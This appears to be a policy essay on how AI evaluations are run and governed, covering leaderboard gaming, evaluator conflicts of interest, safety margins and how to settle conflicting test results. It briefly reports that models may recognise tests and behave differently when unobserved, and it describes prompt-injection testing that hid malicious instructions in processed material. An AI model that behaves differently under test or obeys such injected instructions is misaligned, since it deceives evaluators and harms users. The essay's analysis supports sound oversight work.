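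Collecting new votes corrects for a model's lucky scores, but not for its being built to please voters. LMArena described the Llama 4 model that Meta entered as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly released version separately. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related benchmark but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that this benchmark uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard.

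The leaderboard has since adopted some safeguards. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score based on votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once testing of a public model starts, nobody can stop it or hide the score. But companies can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time.

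### A laboratory test for cars, then a test on the road

Car emissions testing shows how far a company may go when it knows the test in advance. In Europe, new cars used to be tested on rollers in a laboratory, following a standard cycle of speeds. Engineers could tune an engine for that cycle without making it much cleaner on the road. Volkswagen went further and installed software that detected the test and turned up the emission controls. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of its diesel models on American roads and measured nitrogen oxides at 5 to 35 times the legal limit. The following year, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

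The EU kept the laboratory test and added a road test that uses portable equipment. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass both. Road tests vary with traffic, weather and driving style, which makes them harder to rig but less precise, so the EU allowed a tolerance. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Stage, by date for new types of car | Tolerance factor | Limit on the road (mg/km) |
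|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The factor of 2.1 allowed for measurement error and also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the tolerances, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to weaken a limit set by legislators. A higher court overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to sue, and it did not decide whether the tolerances were lawful. An institution that adds a second, noisier test should therefore separate the allowance for measurement error from any concession to industry, and set an end date for the concession.

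AI evaluators face a version of this problem even when engineers are honest, because models can recognise tests themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, however, said there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for goals beyond the task at hand. The closest equivalent to a road test is to monitor models in ordinary use, where they have less reason to suspect an evaluation.

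### Registering tests and reporting every run

Registration requires a developer to state its metric, threshold and method of analysis publicly before it sees any results. Medicine has tried this. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other changes over the same period may explain part of the drop, but we would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data.

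The regulator needs every test result as well as registration. With registration alone, a developer can run private trials first and register only a test it expects to pass, or register five tests and publicise only the one with a good result.

When every test result is reported, shopping for a clean one can produce evidence against the developer. In the earlier example, when shopping was common, someone who saw one clean result put the chance of danger at 7%. Suppose the regulator sees that the same system was tested five times independently and flagged four times. About 41 of the 100 dangerous systems would produce that pattern, compared with fewer than one of the 900 safe ones, so the chance of danger is about 99%.

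Enforcement is difficult because a company can run tests on its own computers without anyone else knowing. Treating every internal experiment as a formal result would also be unreasonable, since developers need to test unfinished models to fix them. A workable rule could cover every test by an outside evaluator and every internal test of the version that goes on sale. Evaluators could notify the regulator when a test begins, so that a developer could not quietly cancel it after bad early results.

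### The Gujarat audit experiment

Neither remedy helps if the evaluator skews its findings to please the client. Duflo and colleagues tested a solution with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year.

The system already limited auditors to three consecutive years at the same plant, and they could lose their licences for false reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

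For two years, from 2009, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, about $900, which covered the cost and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
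- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Repeat visits to plants under the old system showed how unreliable the audits were. Auditors reported only 7% of those plants above the limit for suspended particles, while the independent engineers found 59% above it. The auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

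The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained, with 39% of particle readings still just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat visits.

More honest measurement under the new system also led plants to pollute less, mainly where a bad result had serious consequences. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

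The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional repeat visits.

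This solution is harder to apply to AI. Independent engineers could measure the same chimney a week or two later and treat their reading as the truth, but nobody can measure a model's danger in a similar way. An independent laboratory could still repeat a random sample of the tests that an evaluator reports. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not a poorly chosen test.

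### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

As of late 2026, no AI company works under a system like Gujarat's. NPR reports that no law requires outside evaluation, and six large companies have only promised the White House to use independent evaluators. Each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates separate terms with them.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Needs no approval; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information |
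| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports; OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Public reports; OpenAI can remove confidential information |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* places Anthropic's terms for METR and SecureBio within a system of three access levels. Evaluators on the middle level see more than SecureBio does and can publish without permission. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic told Reuters it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. A new evaluator therefore has to earn the company's trust before it can publish freely, which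 gives it a reason to criticise gently at first.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms are narrower. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages, researchers told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

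Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the objection is strong, since a company that picks the evaluators can choose people likely to reach a favourable verdict without altering the report. However, Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so readers will at least be able to learn what it could not examine.

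Evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when AI companies don't pay them. METR takes no payment from these companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship". Some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company employees, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. An evaluator like METR depends on future access as Gujarat's auditors depended on repeat business.

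Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest, because it is one of Anthropic's evaluators and another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators do no other significant business with the companies they examine and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture does not appear to meet the first condition.

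The Forum, an association of evaluators, has also published a standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot address the pressure evaluators face to protect their future access. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the Forum's members share funders and personnel, and that much of the money comes from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with catastrophic AI risk. This funding may bias evaluators towards finding danger, while their dependence on access biases them against it, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

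Under the AEF-1 standard, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got only four days, although the standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A clean result from such a short test is weak evidence of safety, even if the evaluator is honest.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also want an official body to oversee auditors, and urgent work on ways to pay them that don't depend on the company under review. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they know the problem well but also stand to gain from a larger market for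 audits.

A system closer to Gujarat's would charge developers a fee, pay evaluators from a common fund and let a public body assign them. Random assignment would be difficult, because only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI and fewer can evaluate the most advanced models. The public body could instead choose from a short list of qualified evaluators and guarantee each one a minimum period of access. It would also have to protect trade secrets. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. That would reduce leaks, but an evaluator with a single client has more to lose by offending it.

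## Setting thresholds and acting while a disagreement is open

Assigning evaluators independently, as the researchers did in Gujarat, removes one source of bias, but two honest evaluators can reach opposite verdicts on the same AI system, and it may take months to find out which is right. An institution can prepare by setting thresholds that allow for error and deciding what will happen to the system while the disagreement is open.

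### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and the lower score at which safeguards become compulsory. It prevents misses but causes more false alarms.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its true score on a test of hacking skill reaches 60 points. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a true score of 64 and 900 have a true score of 52. The test's random error has a standard deviation of five points, so about a third of measured scores are off by more than five points.

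| Score that triggers safeguards | Margin | Misses | False alarms | Total, if a miss counts as ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 21.2 | 49 | 261 |
| 58 | 2 | 11.5 | 104 | 219 |
| 56 | 4 | 5.5 | 191 | 245 |
| 54 | 6 | 2.3 | 310 | 333 |

The first two points of margin add between five and six false alarms for each miss they prevent. The next two add 14, and the two after that add 37. The best margin is therefore about two points if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, and about six points if it is as bad as 50.

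A more precise test is better than a wide margin. With half the random error and no margin, the regulator would have the same 5.5 misses as under the four-point margin, but less than one false alarm instead of 191. If the error comes only from the choice of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions.

Some errors mostly understate what a model can do, because testers often fail to draw out all its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest hacking test. The institute stressed that the results show the minimum the models can do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A margin that covers only random error would therefore be too small.

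A safety margin measured in points would have given no warning on Zero Energy. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and then the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. When results can jump like this, the margin has to be based on an easier test. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had solved the institute's easier network in April. If a rule had required the first safeguards once a model solved that network, they would have been in place months before a model solved Zero Energy.

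### Grey zones and duties that rise in steps

With a single threshold, a tiny difference in evidence can separate full safeguards from none. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, a regulator with only those two options should act once the chance that a system is dangerous passes one in 11, or about 9%. A system with an 8% chance would then face no safeguards, while one with a 10% chance would face all of them.

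A grey zone is a range between "clear" and "act" in which lighter duties apply, such as customer identity checks and closer monitoring. Suppose full safeguards prevent all the harm from a dangerous system, while light ones prevent 80% of it at a quarter of the burden. The table shows the expected loss from each option, measured in false alarms per system, for the 1,000 systems and two tests in the earlier example.

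| Test results | Chance of danger | No safeguards | Light safeguards | Full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test flags | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| One test flags | 16.5% | 1.65 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Both tests flag | 88% | 8.77 | 1.78 | 0.12 |

Light safeguards have the lowest expected loss when the chance of danger is between about 3% and 27%, so a disputed system belongs in this grey zone. The zone's width depends on how well the light safeguards work. If they prevented only 40% of the harm, the zone would shrink to 6–11%, and a disputed system would need full safeguards.

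OpenAI takes on more duties as a model's rating for each type of danger rises to "High" and then "Critical". It rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical threats, but only Astra High for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating for biology but isn't confident that they don't. He worries less about a mistake because both are already rated Critical for cybersecurity. That reassurance applies only to safeguards that work against both dangers, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. A filter on hacking requests will not stop questions about viruses.

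Each step also needs a mandatory response, because agreeing on a threshold does not settle much if companies can choose their own. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to be about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards to restrict its most dangerous uses, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

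### A lower threshold for lifting safeguards

In the margin example, safeguards start at 58. If a model's true level is exactly 58, half its test scores will fall above the line and half below. With a test every three months, the safeguards would switch on and off at random, and customers could not plan around them.

The regulator can avoid this by using a lower threshold for lifting safeguards than for imposing them. Suppose safeguards start at 58 and end only after a score below 50. The borderline model then has about a 20% chance of losing its safeguards within four tests, compared with 94% under a single threshold. Developers also gain less from repeating a test until they get a lucky score.

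This stability keeps safe models restricted for longer. A wrongly restricted model with a true level of 52 has a 34% chance of release at each test, down from 88%, so it will need about three tests on average. The lower threshold must also be one that an affordable test could show a model has met. Otherwise, a temporary safeguard would become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### When to order a third test

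A third test is worth ordering only if its result could change the decision. In this example, which leaves out light safeguards for now, one test has flagged a system and the other has cleared it. The system has a 16.5% chance of being dangerous, and missing a dangerous system is as bad as ten false alarms.

Releasing the system has an expected loss equivalent to 1.65 false alarms. Restricting it has an expected loss of 0.84, the chance that the restriction is needless, so restriction is the better choice if the regulator has to decide now.

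Now add an independent third test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Of the 194 disputed systems, 32 are dangerous, and the test misses 6.4 of them. It wrongly flags 16.2 of the 162 safe ones. If the regulator follows the third test, the average cost is

(6.4 × 10 + 16.2)/194 = 0.41.

The third test lowers the expected cost from 0.84 to 0.41 of the cost of a false alarm, so it is worth running if its price and any harm from waiting total no more than 0.42 of that cost (calculated from unrounded figures). If a false alarm costs $5 million, the limit is about $2.1 million, slightly more than the laboratory trial of novices cost.

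| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Better choice without a third test | Expected cost | Cost with a third test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Release | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 5 | Release, narrowly | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 10 | Restrict | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 20 | Restrict | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 50 | Restrict | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |

The third test is most useful when the choice between release and restriction is close. It is no use once a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, because a system that passes still has a 4.2% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator would restrict it anyway. The regulator then needs a more sensitive test. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the third test must catch more than about 91% of dangerous systems before a clean result could justify release. It would have to catch even more if it tended to miss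 the same dangerous systems as the other two tests.

### Interim measures and steps nobody can undo

An interim measure is a temporary, reversible safeguard that applies during the investigation. It reduces the harm a dangerous system can do before the result is known.

Suppose the product will be on sale for two years, with the harm from a miss and the burden of a false alarm spread evenly over that time. The third test takes three months. The expected loss is 0.47 if the safeguards stay on until the result and 0.57 if they stay off. Both are better than restricting the system for the full two years without another test, which has an expected loss of 0.84. With the safeguards off, waiting for the test becomes worse than that restriction if the test takes more than about eight months. With the safeguards on, waiting is never worse, leaving aside the price of the test.

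Light safeguards further reduce the loss from waiting, but they also make the third test less valuable. If the regulator can use them both before and after the result, the test is worth only about 0.20 of a false alarm instead of 0.42. A regulator with a good middle option can therefore accept more uncertainty before running another test.

Interim measures work only while the institution can still reverse its decision. If a company publishes a disputed model's weights, the expected loss is equivalent to 1.65 false alarms, and no later test result can reduce it, so the company has to run the third test before publishing. Because it can end a delay at any time but cannot undo publication, it should withhold the weights by default while the verdicts conflict.

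Withholding a model's weights also has a drawback, because researchers and smaller companies cannot use the model. It achieves less if someone else is about to publish an equally capable one. Fakti.bg reports that the UK institute thinks open-weight models may reach the level of its Zero Energy results in 2027, so a dispute about this capability may be worth settling only if it can be settled quickly.

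The weights decision also calls for different tests. A company can put filters around a model that it runs itself, but those filters do not come with the downloaded files, so a test for publication should examine the model without them. Zico Kolter of the safety company Gray Swan says that businesses hosting an open-weight model want it to have reasonable alignment built in. Gray Swan tested models by hiding malicious instructions in material that they processed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, Gray Swan compromised one of Nvidia's open models 94.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time.

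### A procedure for conflicting results

The first step is to check both results for mistakes, since this takes little effort and sometimes resolves the conflict. In the Zero Energy test, a technical error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one.

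If both results hold up, the investigators should identify the assumption on which the results differ. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. With a threshold of 80%, these scores would give opposite verdicts on the same model solely because of the difference in memory. If users can get the better software, a judgement about danger should use the higher score.

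The assumption can also be about how the model interprets the test. OpenAI found that a model's interpretation of what a test is checking helps explain why some models heed warnings more often in everyday use than in tests.

The next step is to find a test for which the rival explanations predict different results. In the biology dispute, novices may have failed because they lacked manual skill or because the AI gave them bad plans. Researchers could give ten novices a plan that an expert has checked. Perhaps one or two would succeed if the obstacle is manual skill, compared with perhaps five if it was bad plans. Another written benchmark would not help, since both explanations are compatible with a high score. The UK institute is taking this approach with the next version of Zero Energy, in which it expects to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with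 some access.

An investigation also needs a deadline and a default verdict, which applies until the deadline and stays in force if the question is still unsettled then. The choice of default should depend on how harmful a miss would be compared with a false alarm. Delay can benefit the party the default favors, as with the EU's pesticide approvals, so that party should not be able to extend the deadline alone.

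Finally, the institution should publish its reasons, including the assumption that decided the matter and the evidence that would change its mind. It should also date any later changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a public change log that lets readers who relied on the first version see what changed. Six days after publication, OpenAI used the log to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

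### Who should decide?

The person who settles a conflict should not have produced either result and should not stand to gain from the outcome. This rules out the developer and both evaluators, though they can still give evidence.

Government institutes are an obvious alternative. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies. The American institute has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the agreements are voluntary, so a company could withdraw after an unwelcome decision. An institute that ran one of the conflicting tests would also have to hand the case to another body, perhaps its counterpart abroad.

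Any of these bodies would depend on expert judgement, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence of how reliable that is. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair. Random choice would match about 50% of the time.

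| | All judgements | Judgements made with strong confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only when researchers had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, which was true of fewer than one in five comparisons. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

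For the final benchmark of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence judgements made after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Agreement on these was 77%, or 83% on the 50 pairs they could check more directly. These higher figures describe only clear cases, and a regulator also has to deal with unclear ones.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy. If there is a right answer and two researchers each have a chance *a* of finding it independently, they agree with probability

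*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 53% then means each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% means about 87%. A majority vote of three people who are each right 62% of the time would be right 68% of the time, and a vote of nine would be right 78%. Experts with similar training probably share some errors, so real panels would do worse. Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from judging whether a system is dangerous, but both involve assessing the quality of a study without knowing the correct answer.

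AI models did no better than the researchers. Their scores on the 92 pairs ranged from about 41% to 60%, with a margin of error of roughly ten points, and only Claude Fable 5 scored slightly above chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although they were instructed not to. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while each model judged alone.

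Zvi's *AI #195* reported in November that once a shortcut is removed, scores on the benchmark fall over time, especially for OpenAI's models, until they are below chance. He suggests that the models may simply have a different research philosophy. That is plausible because random guessing would score about 50%. A model that reliably scores lower must be applying some consistent standard that the researchers don't share, but the benchmark cannot show whose standard is better.

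Models do better at research when success is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that AI agents could reduce known failures in other models, such as deception, and that the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Public benchmarks measured success, so nobody had to rely on taste. An adjudicator could therefore use AI for tasks whose results people can check, such as rerunning analyses and looking for errors. *IDEAlign* (2026), a study of educational data, similarly concludes that AI judges are useful for sorting cases but not for replacing human review.

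### Opening the evidence to outsiders

If qualified people often disagree, the public has little reason to accept one evaluator's verdict on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

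She expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they now find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Trade secrets and limited staff time prevent full openness. Even in its report on the Hugging Face attack, which Cotra considers fairly transparent, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. METR's later assessment of Anthropic was even less open because of the company's redactions. When publishing the evidence would be dangerous, a second group of experts could examine all of it in confidence and publish whether they agree.

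Open evidence may not produce agreement. The researchers in the TASTE study read the same proposals and still disagreed. But open evidence would let readers tell a dispute about values or methods from a misreading, which another reader can correct.

### Fixed rules or expert discretion

Fixed rules let developers know in advance what a result will mean, and they are harder to bend under pressure. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes numerical thresholds for each stage of an AI system's life, with set conditions for advancing the system, withdrawing it or referring the case to someone more senior. It also proposes fixing the criteria for judging the framework itself before anyone tests it, so that nobody can adjust a threshold to suit the results. Catapang has not yet shown that the framework works in practice.

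The case for discretion is that rules go out of date. A rule based on the forecast that no 2026 model would solve Zero Energy would have failed within the year. A rule that specified the standard software for ARC-AGI-3 would have excluded the 99.9% score. An expert can consider such evidence immediately, but can also find a respectable reason for whatever decision is convenient.

How much discretion experts should have to overrule a rule depends on how accurate they are compared with it. Suppose the rule gives the right verdict 80% of the time and an expert is right 62% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the rule is right in about 71% of cases, so the expert should not overrule it. If the expert is instead right 87% of the time, as the agreement on TASTE's clearest pairs would imply, the expert is right in about 62% of disagreements and should be able to overrule the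 rule.

This supports letting a rule set the default and allowing experts to override it only if they reach the same view separately and remain strongly confident after discussion. They should be able to tighten a reversible safeguard quickly, but need stronger evidence to loosen one. If a case reveals a fault in the rule, the institution can override it for that case and apply the rewritten rule only to later ones. This prevents developers from lobbying for a new threshold after seeing their own scores.
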